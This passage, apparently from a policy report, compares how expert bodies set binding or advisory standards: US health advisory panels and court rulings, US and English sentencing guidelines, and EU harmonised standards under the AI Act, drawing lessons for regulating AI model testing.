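The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that the health secretary can dismiss Task Force members at will and can block a recommendation before it takes effect, so they are inferior officers whom he may appoint. Insurers have at least a year before they must cover a newly recommended service, and the majority reasoned that the secretary could step in during that time. Justice Thomas, in dissent, argued that Congress had never given the secretary the power to appoint the members. The ruling saved free coverage for the services on the list, but did so by confirming that one politician controls the panel. Less than two weeks later, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, postponed the Task Force's July meeting.

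*FCC v. Consumers' Research*, which the Court decided on the same day, concerned a private body. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) collects money from telecoms companies to subsidise service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. A private non-profit company estimates the fund's needs each quarter, and the FCC uses those estimates to set the rate that telecoms companies pay. The challengers said the FCC had handed the company a power to tax. One fact in their favour was that the estimates count as approved if the FCC does nothing for 14 days.

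The Court upheld this scheme, again by six to three. Justice Kagan wrote for the majority that the company advises and the FCC sets the rate, and that the FCC appoints the company's board and can revise its figures. So American law lets a private body do most of the technical work if an official can reject the result. A federal statute that bound frontier developers to whatever tests an industry body published, with no official able to reject them, would invite the same challenge and be harder to defend. Britain has no equivalent of the Appointments Clause, so Parliament can make a minister follow a committee.

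### Changing the panel

An official who can't ignore a panel can still replace its members. On 9 June 2025 Kennedy dismissed all 17 members of ACIP, which he called a "rubber stamp for industry profit-taking agendas", and began naming successors within days. Romanik writes in *Congress Must Protect the CDC From Politics* that no previous health secretary had done this. The new committee withdrew the recommendation that all babies receive a hepatitis B vaccine at birth. In January 2026 the health department cut the routine childhood schedule by about a third without asking the committee to vote.

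The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Boston, suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointments, all the new committee's votes and the January schedule, according to the academy and NPR's *Federal judge halts RFK Jr.'s changes to children's vaccine policies* (2026). Murphy relied partly on the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires the membership of federal advisory panels to be fairly balanced. He wrote that, even on a generous reading, only six of the fifteen members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Owermohle, Christensen and Tirrell (2026), in *Federal vaccine panel in disarray after judge blocks changes*, quote his conclusion that the committee "as currently constituted cannot meet".

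The committee has not met since December 2025. The government has appealed only against the suspension of the appointments. At a hearing on 6 October, its lawyer, Matthew Zorn, argued that the order made it pointless to choose new members because a court might block them too (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked* reports that experts told *The Guardian* that nothing prevented Kennedy from appointing a new committee by the proper procedure. The CDC asked for nominations on 30 October. The next meeting is due in late February 2027, according to Jaxen in *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a blog that supports Kennedy's programme.

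Ron Kroening, a 63-year-old with asthma, paid $40 for Moderna's new flu vaccine, which regulators had approved in August for people aged 50 and over. He said his insurer refused to cover it because ACIP had not recommended it. In some states, pharmacists may not give a vaccine at all without the committee's recommendation. Any law that relies on a panel to update its standards risks similar delays, so it should specify who may act when the panel can't meet. If a panel alone could replace an outdated test for AI models, developers might keep using it for a year while lawyers argued about the panel's members.

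CASAC has changed even more often. The first Trump administration replaced its members, and the Biden administration did the same in 2021. EPA dismissed all the members again in January 2025, and in spring 2026 it began to form a new committee, with Tony Cox back as chair. Foley Hoag suggests that judges may give the committee's advice less weight if they see each president choose his own scientists. The duty to answer would then lose much of its force, because an Administrator who has picked a friendly committee has few disagreements with it to explain, and judges would have less reason to trust the committee's support.

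### The case for political control

Defenders of these powers argue that political control makes binding advice legitimate. People who pay insurance premiums bear the cost of an "A" grade from the Task Force. They never voted for its members, but they can vote against a president whose health secretary approves bad recommendations. The majority in *Braidwood* reasoned similarly, tracing responsibility from the Task Force through the secretary and the President to the voters. Experts also make choices that are not scientific, as CASAC did when it recommended a margin of safety for ozone. A panel can be too close to an industry or slow to accept new evidence, and a secretary who believes it has failed needs a way to correct it.

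This is a good argument for letting a minister overrule a panel, but a weaker one for letting him replace the panel whenever he expects to disagree. A minister who openly rejects advice takes responsibility for the decision, and voters can compare his reasons with the experts'. If he replaces the experts first, the same decision looks to the public like the new panel's independent view, and he is harder to hold responsible. An AI regulator might be tempted to replace a panel whose advice would delay a profitable model.

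The rules on appointment and tenure show how exposed each panel is.

| Panel | Who appoints the members | Tenure | What the advice does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean air committee (CASAC) | EPA's Administrator | No fixed term in the Clean Air Act | EPA must explain important differences |
| Vaccine committee (ACIP) | Health secretary | Terms of up to four years | Triggers insurance coverage once the CDC adopts it |
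| Preventive Services Task Force | Health secretary | Four-year terms, but removable at will | "A" and "B" grades trigger insurance coverage |
| Vaccination committee (JCVI) | UK health ministers | Fixed terms, renewable | Health secretary must carry out qualifying advice in England |
| Reactor safeguards committee | NRC | Four-year terms set by statute | NRC must receive it but may disagree |

Staggered terms normally leave a new minister with most of the existing panel, but they offer little protection if he can dismiss everyone at once. Rules about qualifications have proved more useful. Murphy could measure Kennedy's appointees against ACIP's charter, which requires members to know about immunisation. A statute that required only "experts" would have given him a less specific standard to apply.

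Conflict-of-interest rules can protect a panel, but they can also be used to purge it. Members of ACIP, the Task Force and JCVI declare their interests and stay out of decisions that would affect those interests. In 2017 EPA went further and barred scientists who held EPA research grants from serving on its committees. The policy excluded many university researchers but not people who worked for the industries EPA regulates, and a federal court struck it down in 2020. Many of the people who know how to test the most capable AI models have worked for the companies that build them, so a total ban would leave a frontier AI panel short of knowledge. Recusing members from decisions about their former employers is probably the better rule.

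Publishing a panel's advice takes few resources, and a minister can't easily undo it. CASAC's letters, JCVI's minutes and the reactor committee's reports are public, and the Task Force publishes its draft recommendations for comment. Even if a minister replaces a panel, anyone can compare the old panel's advice with the new panel's. A panel on AI would have to withhold some details of dangerous tests, but it could still publish its conclusions and any dissents.

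Romanik wants Congress to write ACIP into statute with clear qualifications, a transparent appointment process and removal only for cause. A secretary who departed from its advice would have to explain why in public and separate the science from considerations such as cost. The majority in *Braidwood* relied on the secretary's power to dismiss Task Force members as well as his power to block their recommendations. Under that reasoning, a panel whose members he could not dismiss and whose advice he could not block would probably fail. Romanik's plan would have a better chance because it protects members from dismissal but leaves the final decision to the secretary.

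## Sentencing guidelines for courts, from 1984

The United States Sentencing Commission writes guidelines on how severely federal judges should punish each crime. Its amendments take effect without any minister's approval unless Congress stops them, a power that Romanik would withhold from a vaccine panel. The guidelines bound judges from 1987 until January 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Their text barely changed, and the Commission has records of sentences from both periods, so the ruling is an unusually good test of what difference it makes for a standard to be binding. England and Wales moved in the opposite direction in 2010, when a duty to consider guidelines became a duty to follow them.

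### How an American judge computes a range

Before the guidelines, a federal judge could choose any sentence within wide statutory limits, and a parole commission later decided when to release the prisoner. In 1974 researchers gave 50 judges from New York, Connecticut and Vermont the same case files. In one extortion case, the harshest judge chose 20 years in prison and a $65,000 fine, while the most lenient chose three years and no fine.

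Congress responded with the Sentencing Reform Act of 1984, which abolished federal parole and created the U.S. Sentencing Commission. The Commission's *Federal Sentencing* (2025) describes a body of up to seven voting members, whom the President nominates and the Senate confirms. At least three must be federal judges, and no more than four may belong to the same party. A judge's primary duty is to impose a sentence that is sufficient, but not greater than necessary, to serve purposes such as punishment and deterrence, and the guidelines supply the detail. Congress also required narrow sentencing ranges, in which the top may exceed the bottom by no more than 25% or six months, whichever is greater.

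A judge finds the sentencing range by working out an offence level from 1 to 43 and a criminal history category from I to VI, then looking up the box where they meet in a grid of 258, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process* explains. Suppose a woman pleads guilty to a wire fraud that cost one company $600,000, with no other aggravating features. She has one minor earlier conviction, which keeps her in category I. Her offence starts at level 7. The loss table in the November 2025 manual adds 14 levels for a loss above $550,000, and a prompt guilty plea normally takes off three, which leaves level 18. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) gives a range of 27 to 33 months for level 18 in category I. If her criminal record put her in category VI, the range would be 57 to 71 months.

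Until 2005 the judge had to choose a sentence within that six-month range unless the Commission had approved a reason for going outside it, or the case had a feature the Commission had not adequately considered. This was close to the English duty to follow guidelines, but the range was far narrower and the exception was tighter.

### The yearly amendments

Each June the Commission publishes its priorities and invites comments. It normally releases proposed amendments in January and votes on them in April, according to Mondaq's *2026 Proposed Amendments To The Federal Sentencing Guidelines* (2026). It must send the amendments to Congress by 1 May, and they take effect on 1 November unless Congress passes a law against them.

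Congress seldom intervenes, but its veto can keep a bad standard in force. The original guidelines treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. In 1995 the Commission voted to treat the two drugs alike, and Congress passed a law rejecting the change. Most crack defendants were Black, and they continued to receive much longer sentences than people who had sold the same weight of powder. Congress reduced the ratio to 18 to 1 only in 2010.

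The process also stops when the Commission has fewer than four members, because it needs four votes to adopt an amendment. This happened from early 2019 until August 2022. Shortly before that, Congress had passed a law letting prisoners ask judges directly for early release on compassionate grounds, but the Commission's policy statement described the old procedure until November 2023.

Even a full Commission can neglect an obvious update. It did not adjust the loss table for inflation between 2015 and 2026, although prices rose by about 36% between 2014 and 2025, so sentences for fraud became harsher in real terms without anyone deciding they should. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raise the thresholds, effective 1 November 2026. Under the new table, a $600,000 loss adds 12 levels instead of 14, and the range for the woman in the example falls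 to 21 to 27 months. An automatic link to the price index would have adjusted the thresholds every year.

The same package removes 26 provisions that courts had not applied in five years. One lengthened sentences for evading military service while the draft was in operation. Another raised the offense level for obscene broadcasts between six in the morning and eleven at night. Such provisions resemble the rules on felt hats that Robens found in British factory law. The Commission postponed more ambitious changes, including a plan to halve the number of steps in the loss table, according to Mondaq's *The Inflation Adjustment* (2026).

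The Commission can amend its explanatory commentary without waiting for Congress. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that judges must follow the commentary unless it conflicts with the guideline it explains or with other federal law. On 13 October 2026 the justices heard *Beaird v. U.S.*, which asks whether courts must still defer to the commentary in this way (Ghose, O'Connell and Eriksen, 2026, *What's At Stake As Justices Rethink Sentencing Commentary*). At the hearing, some justices worried that a change would lead thousands of prisoners to ask for new sentences (Bantz, 2026, *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*). Commentary lets a standard-setter correct mistakes quickly, but also change what a standard requires without the legislature's review.

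### Congress may delegate the job

By the time John Mistretta's case reached the Supreme Court, more than a hundred trial judges had ruled the new guidelines unconstitutional. Mistretta, who had pleaded guilty to a cocaine offence, argued that Congress had handed its lawmaking power to the Commission. He also objected that judges sat on the Commission alongside non-judges and that the President could appoint and remove its members, which might compromise the judges' independence.

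The Court rejected these arguments by eight votes to one in *Mistretta v. United States* (1989). Justice Blackmun wrote that Congress need only give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Federal Judicial Center notes that the Court had struck down laws for excessive delegation only twice before. The Act went well beyond the minimum by listing the purposes of sentencing, the factors for the Commission to consider and the maximum width of a sentencing range. Blackmun thought that devising penalties for hundreds of crimes was intricate work well suited to an expert body.

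Justice Scalia, the lone dissenter, accepted that agencies make rules while carrying out the law or deciding cases. He objected that the Commission only made rules, and called it "a sort of junior-varsity Congress". The majority replied in part that the guidelines bound judges and did not regulate the public's conduct. A commission that only wrote standards for AI developers would face Scalia's objection and could not rely on that reply. *Mistretta* still helps such a body, because it lets Congress delegate detailed and even contentious choices as long as the statute gives real direction.

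### Booker and the duty to consult

The guidelines lost their binding force because judges were using facts that no jury had found to lengthen sentences. A jury convicted Freddie Booker of a crack offence, and the facts it found carried a guideline range of 210 to 262 months. At sentencing, the judge decided that Booker had probably dealt in much more of the drug and had also obstructed justice. According to PastPaperHero's study guide *United States v. Booker, 543 U.S. 220 (2005)*, these findings raised the range to between 360 months and life, and the judge sentenced him to 360 months.

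Five justices held that this violated the Sixth Amendment right to a jury trial. If the guidelines were binding, any fact that raised the range had to go to a jury and be proved beyond reasonable doubt. As a remedy, a different majority of five struck out the provision that made the guidelines mandatory (U.S. Supreme Court, 2005). Only Justice Ginsburg was in both majorities. The New York Times reported at the time that judges would still have to consult the guidelines and "take them into account", and that appeal courts would review sentences for "reasonableness".

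The Court could instead have kept the guidelines binding and required juries to find the extra facts. William Sessions, a judge who had chaired the Commission, later proposed something similar. Most federal judges preferred the advisory system. The choice shows that making rules binding can raise the standard of proof that is required, so a binding standard may be slower and more expensive to apply than an advisory one with the same text.

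Bissonnette (2006), in *"Consulting" the Federal Sentencing Guidelines After Booker*, complained that the *Booker* opinion had not explained what it meant to "consult" the guidelines. The Supreme Court supplied most of the answer in 2007, when it upheld a sentence of probation for Brian Gall, whose guideline range was 30 to 37 months in prison. Gall had sold ecstasy as a student, then given up drugs and started a business before the police found him. The Court held that a judge must first calculate the range correctly, then consider the wider purposes of sentencing and explain the result, with stronger reasons for a bigger departure. An appeal court may not reverse a sentence just because it would have chosen a different one.

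On the same day, in *Kimbrough v. United States*, the Court allowed judges to depart from the guidelines because they disagreed with the crack ratio itself. The Commission had failed to get rid of the ratio in 1995, but individual judges could now decline to apply it. Advisory guidelines can also let courts act before an amendment takes effect. In *Why Wait?*, Bantz (2026) reported in August that some defence lawyers had persuaded judges to give their clients the benefit of the coming fraud changes early.

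An advisory guideline still has considerable legal effect. Marvin Peugh committed bank fraud in 1999 and 2000, when his guideline range would have been 30 to 37 months. By the time he was sentenced, a newer manual set the range at 70 to 87 months, and he received 70. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that using the harsher manual violated the constitutional ban on increasing a punishment after the crime, even though the judge could have sentenced him outside its range. The duty to take guidelines into account is therefore stronger in American courts than it would be if a statute merely stated it. A judge who miscalculates the range or gives no reasons will probably have to resentence the defendant.

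### How often judges stayed within the range

In the 2002 fiscal year, about 65% of federal sentences fell within the guideline range. Congress made lenient departures harder in 2003, and the share reached about 72% in the first months of 2004. It fell to about 62% in the year after *Booker* and continued to fall after the 2007 decisions. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentence Imposed Relative to the Guideline Range* puts it at 48.6% in 2016, 41.9% in 2022 and 51.5% in 2025.

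The immediate ten-point drop looks large partly because it is measured from the 2004 peak. Compared with 2002, the first year after *Booker* was hardly different, so a study that ended in 2006 would have found that it barely mattered whether the guidelines were binding. Judges seem to have stayed close to the guidelines at first out of habit, then moved away as the Court made clear how much freedom they had and as new judges joined the bench.

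A sentence outside the range does not always mean that the judge rejected the guidelines. In 2025 about a quarter of all sentences were below the range with the prosecution's support, often because the defendant had helped with another investigation. Judges went below the range without that support in about 19% of cases and above it in about 5%. The share of sentences within the range also varies by type of crime. It was 70% for immigration cases, which made up 38% of the total, and 29% for drug trafficking. Without immigration cases, the overall share falls to about 40%. It also varies by court, from 12% in northern California to 76% in western Texas, partly because courts hear different kinds of cases.

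### Did freedom make sentences less equal?

In its reports on race, the Commission compares the sentences of Black and white men after adjusting for the guideline range, the type of crime and other recorded facts. It found that Black men's sentences were around 5% longer than white men's in the year or so before mid-2004 and nearly 20% longer by 2011. This increase appears to be strong evidence that judges used their new freedom unequally. The Commission's 2023 report found a gap of 13.4% for 2017 to 2021, but much of that gap came from decisions about whether to imprison. Among men who went to prison, the gap was 4.7%.

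Jeffery Ulmer, Michael Light and John Kramer (2011) reanalysed the Commission's data and separated the decision to imprison from the length of the sentence. They found that the racial gap in sentence length after *Booker* was no larger than before 2003. The Commission had measured the increase from an unusually low point, just after Congress tightened the rules.

Prosecutors influence the guideline range through the charges they choose, so a study that adjusts for the range can hide earlier unfairness. Sonja Starr and Marit Rehavi (2013) instead followed cases from arrest and compared people arrested for similar conduct. They found that prosecutors' decisions to bring charges with mandatory minimum sentences explained much of the remaining racial gap, and they found no good evidence that *Booker* had widened it.

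Joshua Fischman and Max Schanzenbach (2012), in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, tested whether judges' freedom caused racial disparity by using several changes in the law instead of one. The Supreme Court made it easier for judges to depart from the guidelines in 1996, Congress made it harder in 2003, and the Court made it easier again in 2005 and 2007. If judges' freedom caused the disparity, it should have grown whenever the rules loosened, but they found that it generally shrank or stayed about the same. It did grow after *Booker*, but mainly because of mandatory minimums. Once judges could go below the guidelines, these statutory minimums constrained sentences in more cases, and they affected Black defendants more.

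Crystal Yang reached a less favourable conclusion in *Free at Last?* (2015), finding that the sentencing gap between Black and white defendants grew by almost two months after *Booker*, or about 4% of the average sentence. She also found larger racial gaps among judges appointed after the ruling, who had never sentenced under binding guidelines. For *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (2014), she matched more than 600,000 defendants to their judges. Courts generally assign cases at random, so judges in the same courthouse should receive similar defendants, and lasting differences in their sentences probably come from the judges. A defendant assigned a judge markedly harsher than the court's average could expect about three extra months before *Booker* and about six afterwards.

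Yang's finding about differences between judges is the most convincing of these results, because random assignment of cases to judges controls for many facts that the records omit. It shows that the guidelines made punishment more uniform while they were binding, but not that the uniform sentences were better. If half the judges in a courthouse stopped applying the crack ratio and the other half kept applying it, the differences between them would grow even though some sentences had become fairer. The racial results are weaker evidence, since they depend on the starting year and on what each study adjusts for. *Booker* also applied to every federal court on the same day, which left no unaffected courts for comparison.

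### England's duty to follow

The Court of Appeal issued guideline judgments for judges in England and Wales long before there was a sentencing council. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 set up a Sentencing Guidelines Council and obliged courts to "have regard to" its guidelines. As prison numbers kept rising, a government review in 2007 raised the idea of an American-style sentencing grid. A working group under Lord Justice Gage rejected the grid the next year, partly because judges disliked its rigidity, but supported a firmer duty to follow guidelines. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 created the present Sentencing Council and required courts to follow guidelines unless doing so would be contrary to the interests of justice.

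An English guideline sorts an offence into categories by the harm it caused and the offender's culpability, and gives each category a starting point and a range. The new duty is fairly loose, because the statute requires a sentence only within the range for the whole offence, from the bottom of the least serious category to the top of the most serious. For causing grievous bodily harm with intent, the 2011 guideline set this range at three to 16 years. A judge could choose the wrong category and still comply with the duty, although the defendant might appeal.

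From October 2010 to March 2015, the Council asked Crown Court judges to fill in a form for each sentence. Well over 90% of assault sentences fell within the offence range. A standard-setter can get a high compliance rate by requiring very little, so this figure, about twice the American one, doesn't show that English judges are twice as obedient. An English range can cover 13 years, while the American fraud range in the example covers six months.

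Consistency is a better measure than compliance. José Pina-Sánchez and Robin Linacre (2014) used the Crown Court forms to compare assault sentences before and after the Council's guideline took effect in June 2011, and found that similar cases received more similar sentences afterwards. They had only about eight months of earlier data, all from after the stronger duty began. Nobody had collected comparable forms when courts only had to have regard to guidelines, so the English change, unlike *Booker*, gives little evidence of what the stronger wording achieved. The clearer guideline may have improved consistency more than the duty to follow it did.

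### The dispute over pre-sentence reports

In March 2025 the Council published a revised guideline on when to impose community and prison sentences. It advised courts that they would normally need a pre-sentence report, in which a probation officer describes the offender's background and needs, for offenders from certain groups. These included pregnant women, cultural and racial minorities, young adults and carers, according to *A step backward*, an article by Working Chance, a charity for women with convictions.

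The Council argued that a report gives the judge information but does not determine the sentence. Courts could still order one for anybody. The Council was also concerned about unequal outcomes for some minorities. Opponents replied that a report can make a community sentence more likely, so a white man outside the listed groups might go to prison because nobody had looked into his circumstances. Shabana Mahmood, then Lord Chancellor and justice minister, asked the Council to reconsider. It refused, but when she said she would legislate, it postponed the guideline just before it was due to take effect on 1 April.

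Introducing the bill in the Commons, Mahmood said its purpose was equality before the law, according to Hansard's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill* (2025). The UK Parliament's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill* (2025) barred guidelines about pre-sentence reports from including provisions "framed by reference to different personal characteristics of an offender". Race, religion and cultural background were only examples, so the ban covered more than the groups that had caused the row. Viscount Hailsham, a Conservative peer, proposed allowing such references where the judge thought the characteristic relevant to the sentence. Another peer feared that the bill would become a precedent for similar lists of prohibitions, according to Westminster Brief's *Sentencing Guidelines (Pre-sentence Reports) Bill* (2025). The ban became law on 19 June, less than three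 months after the bill was published.

Parliament was entitled to overrule the Council, and did so openly, in a narrow Act that left the Council's members in place. But the government then sought control over every future guideline. According to Wikipedia's article on the *Sentencing Act 2026*, ministers called this "democratic oversight", while the Institute for Government, a think tank, thought it undermined the Council's independence.

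The final version allows only a limited veto. Section 20 of the *Sentencing Act 2026* (2026), in force since 22 March 2026, requires the Council to obtain the consent of both the Lord Chancellor and the Lord Chief Justice, the head of the judiciary, before it issues a definitive guideline. Either may refuse only if they consider refusal necessary "to maintain public confidence in the criminal justice system", and must then explain the refusal to Parliament. The test still gives a minister wide discretion, because almost any unpopular guideline could threaten public confidence and the Act leaves that judgement to the person refusing.

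Getting consent also takes time. New requirements that courts can add to community sentences came into effect on 1 October 2026. The Sentencing Council had consulted on guidance for them, but announced that it could not add the guidance until the Lord Chancellor and the Lady Chief Justice agreed (Sentencing Council, 2026). In the meantime, it added a note to the guideline telling courts that three of the requirements existed. The Act sets no fixed deadline for a reply, requiring one only "as soon as practicable". An amendment to the US guidelines, by contrast, takes effect if politicians do nothing. A standard that has to change quickly needs the American default, or at least a date after which silence counts as consent.

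### Why guidelines suit courts

When a judge departs from a sentencing guideline, there is a record that others can check. An American judge must complete a form giving specific reasons for a sentence outside the guideline range. The court sends the form to the Commission within 30 days, along with the judgment and the probation officer's report. Most districts keep the form sealed, so the public rarely sees it, but the lawyers hear the judge explain the sentence in court. English judges must also give their reasons in open court.

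The two sides in a case have opposite interests, so each has a reason to look for mistakes. In the United States the defendant can appeal against a harsh sentence and the prosecution against a lenient one. In England the Attorney General can ask the Court of Appeal to increase unduly lenient sentences for many serious offences. An appeal can often correct a wrong sentence while the offender is still serving it. Review is weaker in practice, though, because about 97% of serious US federal convictions follow guilty pleas, and many plea agreements limit the right to appeal.

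Unusual sentences are easier to recognise when there are many cases to compare them with. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annual Report 2025* counts more than 66,000 original sentencings in a year. If one judge gives a fraudster twice the usual sentence, comparison with thousands of other fraud cases can help show whether the reason was special to that defendant. The records can also show when the guideline is at fault. Judges had gradually stopped using the Commission's list of approved reasons for sentencing outside the guideline range and were relying on the general purposes of sentencing instead, so in 2025 the Commission removed that step from the manual.

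Finally, judges, unlike developers, do not make money by departing from a standard, so an appeal court can usually accept their stated reasons as honest. Yang's results suggest, though, that judges' own views affect the sentences they give.

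## European product standards, from 1985 to the AI Act

Manufacturers can save money by interpreting a requirement loosely. Since 1985, European product law has dealt with this mainly by rewarding those who follow a standard. Before then, the European Community tried to write the technical details of each product into legislation. Every member state had to agree to the text, so a directive could take ten years, and some were out of date by the time they were adopted.

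In May 1985 European governments agreed on the New Approach. Legislation would set only the primary duties, called "essential requirements", and private bodies would supply the technical detail in harmonised standards. The toy safety directive of 1988, for example, required that toys for very young children have no parts small enough to swallow or inhale. The matching standard describes a test cylinder roughly as wide as a small child's throat, and a toy fails if a loose part fits inside it. A toy that passes is presumed to conform to the requirement, but a toymaker may instead try to prove that the toy is safe in some other way.

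### From request to citation

Most harmonised standards come from CEN, which covers products in general, and CENELEC, which covers electrical equipment. Their members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. The Commission starts by sending CEN and CENELEC a request that describes the standards it needs and sets a deadline. They may decline. If they accept, a technical committee of experts nominated by the national bodies drafts the text by consensus. The draft then goes to public enquiry, when outsiders can comment and the national bodies vote. The national bodies normally vote again on the finished text.

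Next, the European Commission checks the standard against its request and the law. According to the Commission's February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, officials check whether the text is clear enough to prevent arbitrary choices, whether other people could reproduce its tests, and whether it avoids interpreting the law. If they are satisfied, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. This citation creates the presumption of conformity, and without it a finished standard has no special legal effect.

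The European Parliament or a member state can still lodge a formal objection if it thinks a cited standard falls short of the essential requirements. The Commission must then decide whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. In 2015 it restricted the citation of a standard for earth-moving machinery, so that manufacturers could no longer rely on the clause about how well the driver can see.

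Updating a standard means repeating most of these steps. The presumption applies only to the edition that the Commission cited, so manufacturers who follow an improved edition do not get the presumption until the Commission has assessed and cited that edition too. This is slower than the British method of adopting each new edition automatically, but it ensures that a public official approves every change.

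### Two rulings on private standards

James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin using crushed stone from a supplier, Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. Irish judges asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for such stone, so the Court had to decide whether it could interpret a private document. In *James Elliott* (2016) it held that it could, because a harmonised standard forms part of EU law once the Commission has cited it, even though following it is voluntary. The Court also held that the presumption did not settle whether the stone met Ireland's ordinary rules on the quality of goods, so a company that follows a standard can still lose a case against its customer.

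The judgment described the Commission's role as "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies, which made it harder for the Commission to disclaim responsibility for their work. The Commission rewrote its template for requests, gave officials guidance on checking standards, and began to cite standards through formal legal decisions instead of notices. Accountability improved, but the extra checks took time. When outside consultants assessed finished standards for the Commission, they often found faults so late that the standards bodies had to revise the text or the Commission rejected it.

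The Commission has tried to find faults earlier in the AI standards. Seven of its officials follow the drafting committee as observers without votes, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. They found problems with the level of detail, the scope of the standards and how they fitted together. Early review probably saves time overall, but it adds a stage. The committee finished its draft on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before public enquiry, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). The enquiry draft is dated May 2026.

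The second ruling was about public access to the standards. Standards bodies sell their documents, so a parent who wanted to read the standards for a toy had to pay. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts laws online, and an Irish group called Right to Know asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, three of them on toys. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the standards bodies' copyright. In March 2024 the Court of Justice overturned the refusal, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing documents that form part of EU law.

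The ruling in *Public.Resource.Org* helped people who want to read finished standards more than people who want to know how they were drafted. The Commission argues that drafts, agendas and minutes are not law, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, notes that the Court took no position on such documents. The ruling had no obvious direct effect on the pace of drafting, but it may slow later work because the owners of international standards now have a reason not to let European committees reuse their text, which they could then no longer sell exclusively.

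### Standards for high-risk AI

The AI Act applies the New Approach to AI systems it classes as high-risk. These are systems used for sensitive purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring, education and policing, and AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Articles 9 to 15 contain the essential requirements, including risk management, good training data, automatic logs, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Article 17 also requires a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product. Under Article 40, a system that follows a cited standard is presumed to conform only with the requirements that the standard covers.

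Under the AI Act, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants must examine its training data for bias and tell customers how accurate the software is. The Act does not specify which groups to compare or how many mistakes are too many. The company can answer these questions itself and defend its answers to a regulator, but most companies would rather have a standard to follow.

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the standards on 22 May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law, and gave them until the end of April 2025. Because the request came so early, the experts had to work from a text that Parliament and governments were still changing. When the Commission issued an amended request in 2025, the deadline had already passed and none of the requested standards was finished.

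ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, might have filled one of the gaps. The Commission rejected it for Article 17 because its idea of risk differs from the Act's. International management standards generally deal with risks to an organisation's own objectives, whereas the Act deals with harm to other people. A company could manage risks to itself by buying insurance, for example, but that would not help a job applicant whose CV the software had wrongly ranked at the bottom.

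In October 2025 the standards bodies took exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If the national bodies approved a draft at the enquiry stage, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the second vote, and the committee would deal with comments from the enquiry in the next edition. A standard could therefore gain legal effect before the committee had answered objections raised at the enquiry.

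The first standard was EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The citation came nearly three years and five months after the original request. The Commission's assessment took about three months of this, so most of the delay came from drafting.

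Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the other main standards as still in development in July 2026. Several had just reached public enquiry, so the committee spent the second half of the year on comments and revisions.

| Subject | Standard | Main article of the AI Act | Progress in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | 17 | Adopted in July, cited in October |
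| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Enquiry draft in May |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Enquiry draft in May |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 | In development in July |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | 14 | In development in July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Draft on sale in July |
| Managing bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | In development in July |
| Quality of datasets | prEN 18284 | 10 | In development in July |
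| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | In development in July |

With the first standard, EN 18286, the company with the hiring software can now show that it has proper procedures for testing its product. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, confirms that the presumption covers Article 17. But the company still has no cited standard on what the tests should measure or what result would be acceptable, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the effect when it claims that the standard "changes everything".

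Missing standards can also affect who checks a product. Some product laws allow a manufacturer to certify its own goods if it has applied harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI keeps this option only if it has also applied standards, or an official substitute, covering all the requirements in Articles 8 to 15. Until either exists, it needs an outside certifier, however good its own tests are.

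### The substitute that nobody has used

Article 41 allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" when the standards bodies refuse a request for a standard, miss the deadline, ignore the request's terms or deal inadequately with fundamental rights. The Commission may do this only if no suitable standard has been cited or is likely to be within a reasonable period. It must consult outside experts, and a committee of national governments votes on the text. A provider that follows the specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as it would from following a harmonised standard.

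Common specifications are harder to depart from than harmonised standards. A provider that doesn't follow a common specification must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, while one that doesn't follow a harmonised standard only loses the presumption of conformity. Common specifications therefore work more like Britain's approved codes of practice. This makes the threat of adopting them a useful way to hurry a slow standards committee, because companies would generally prefer a standard that their own experts had helped to write.

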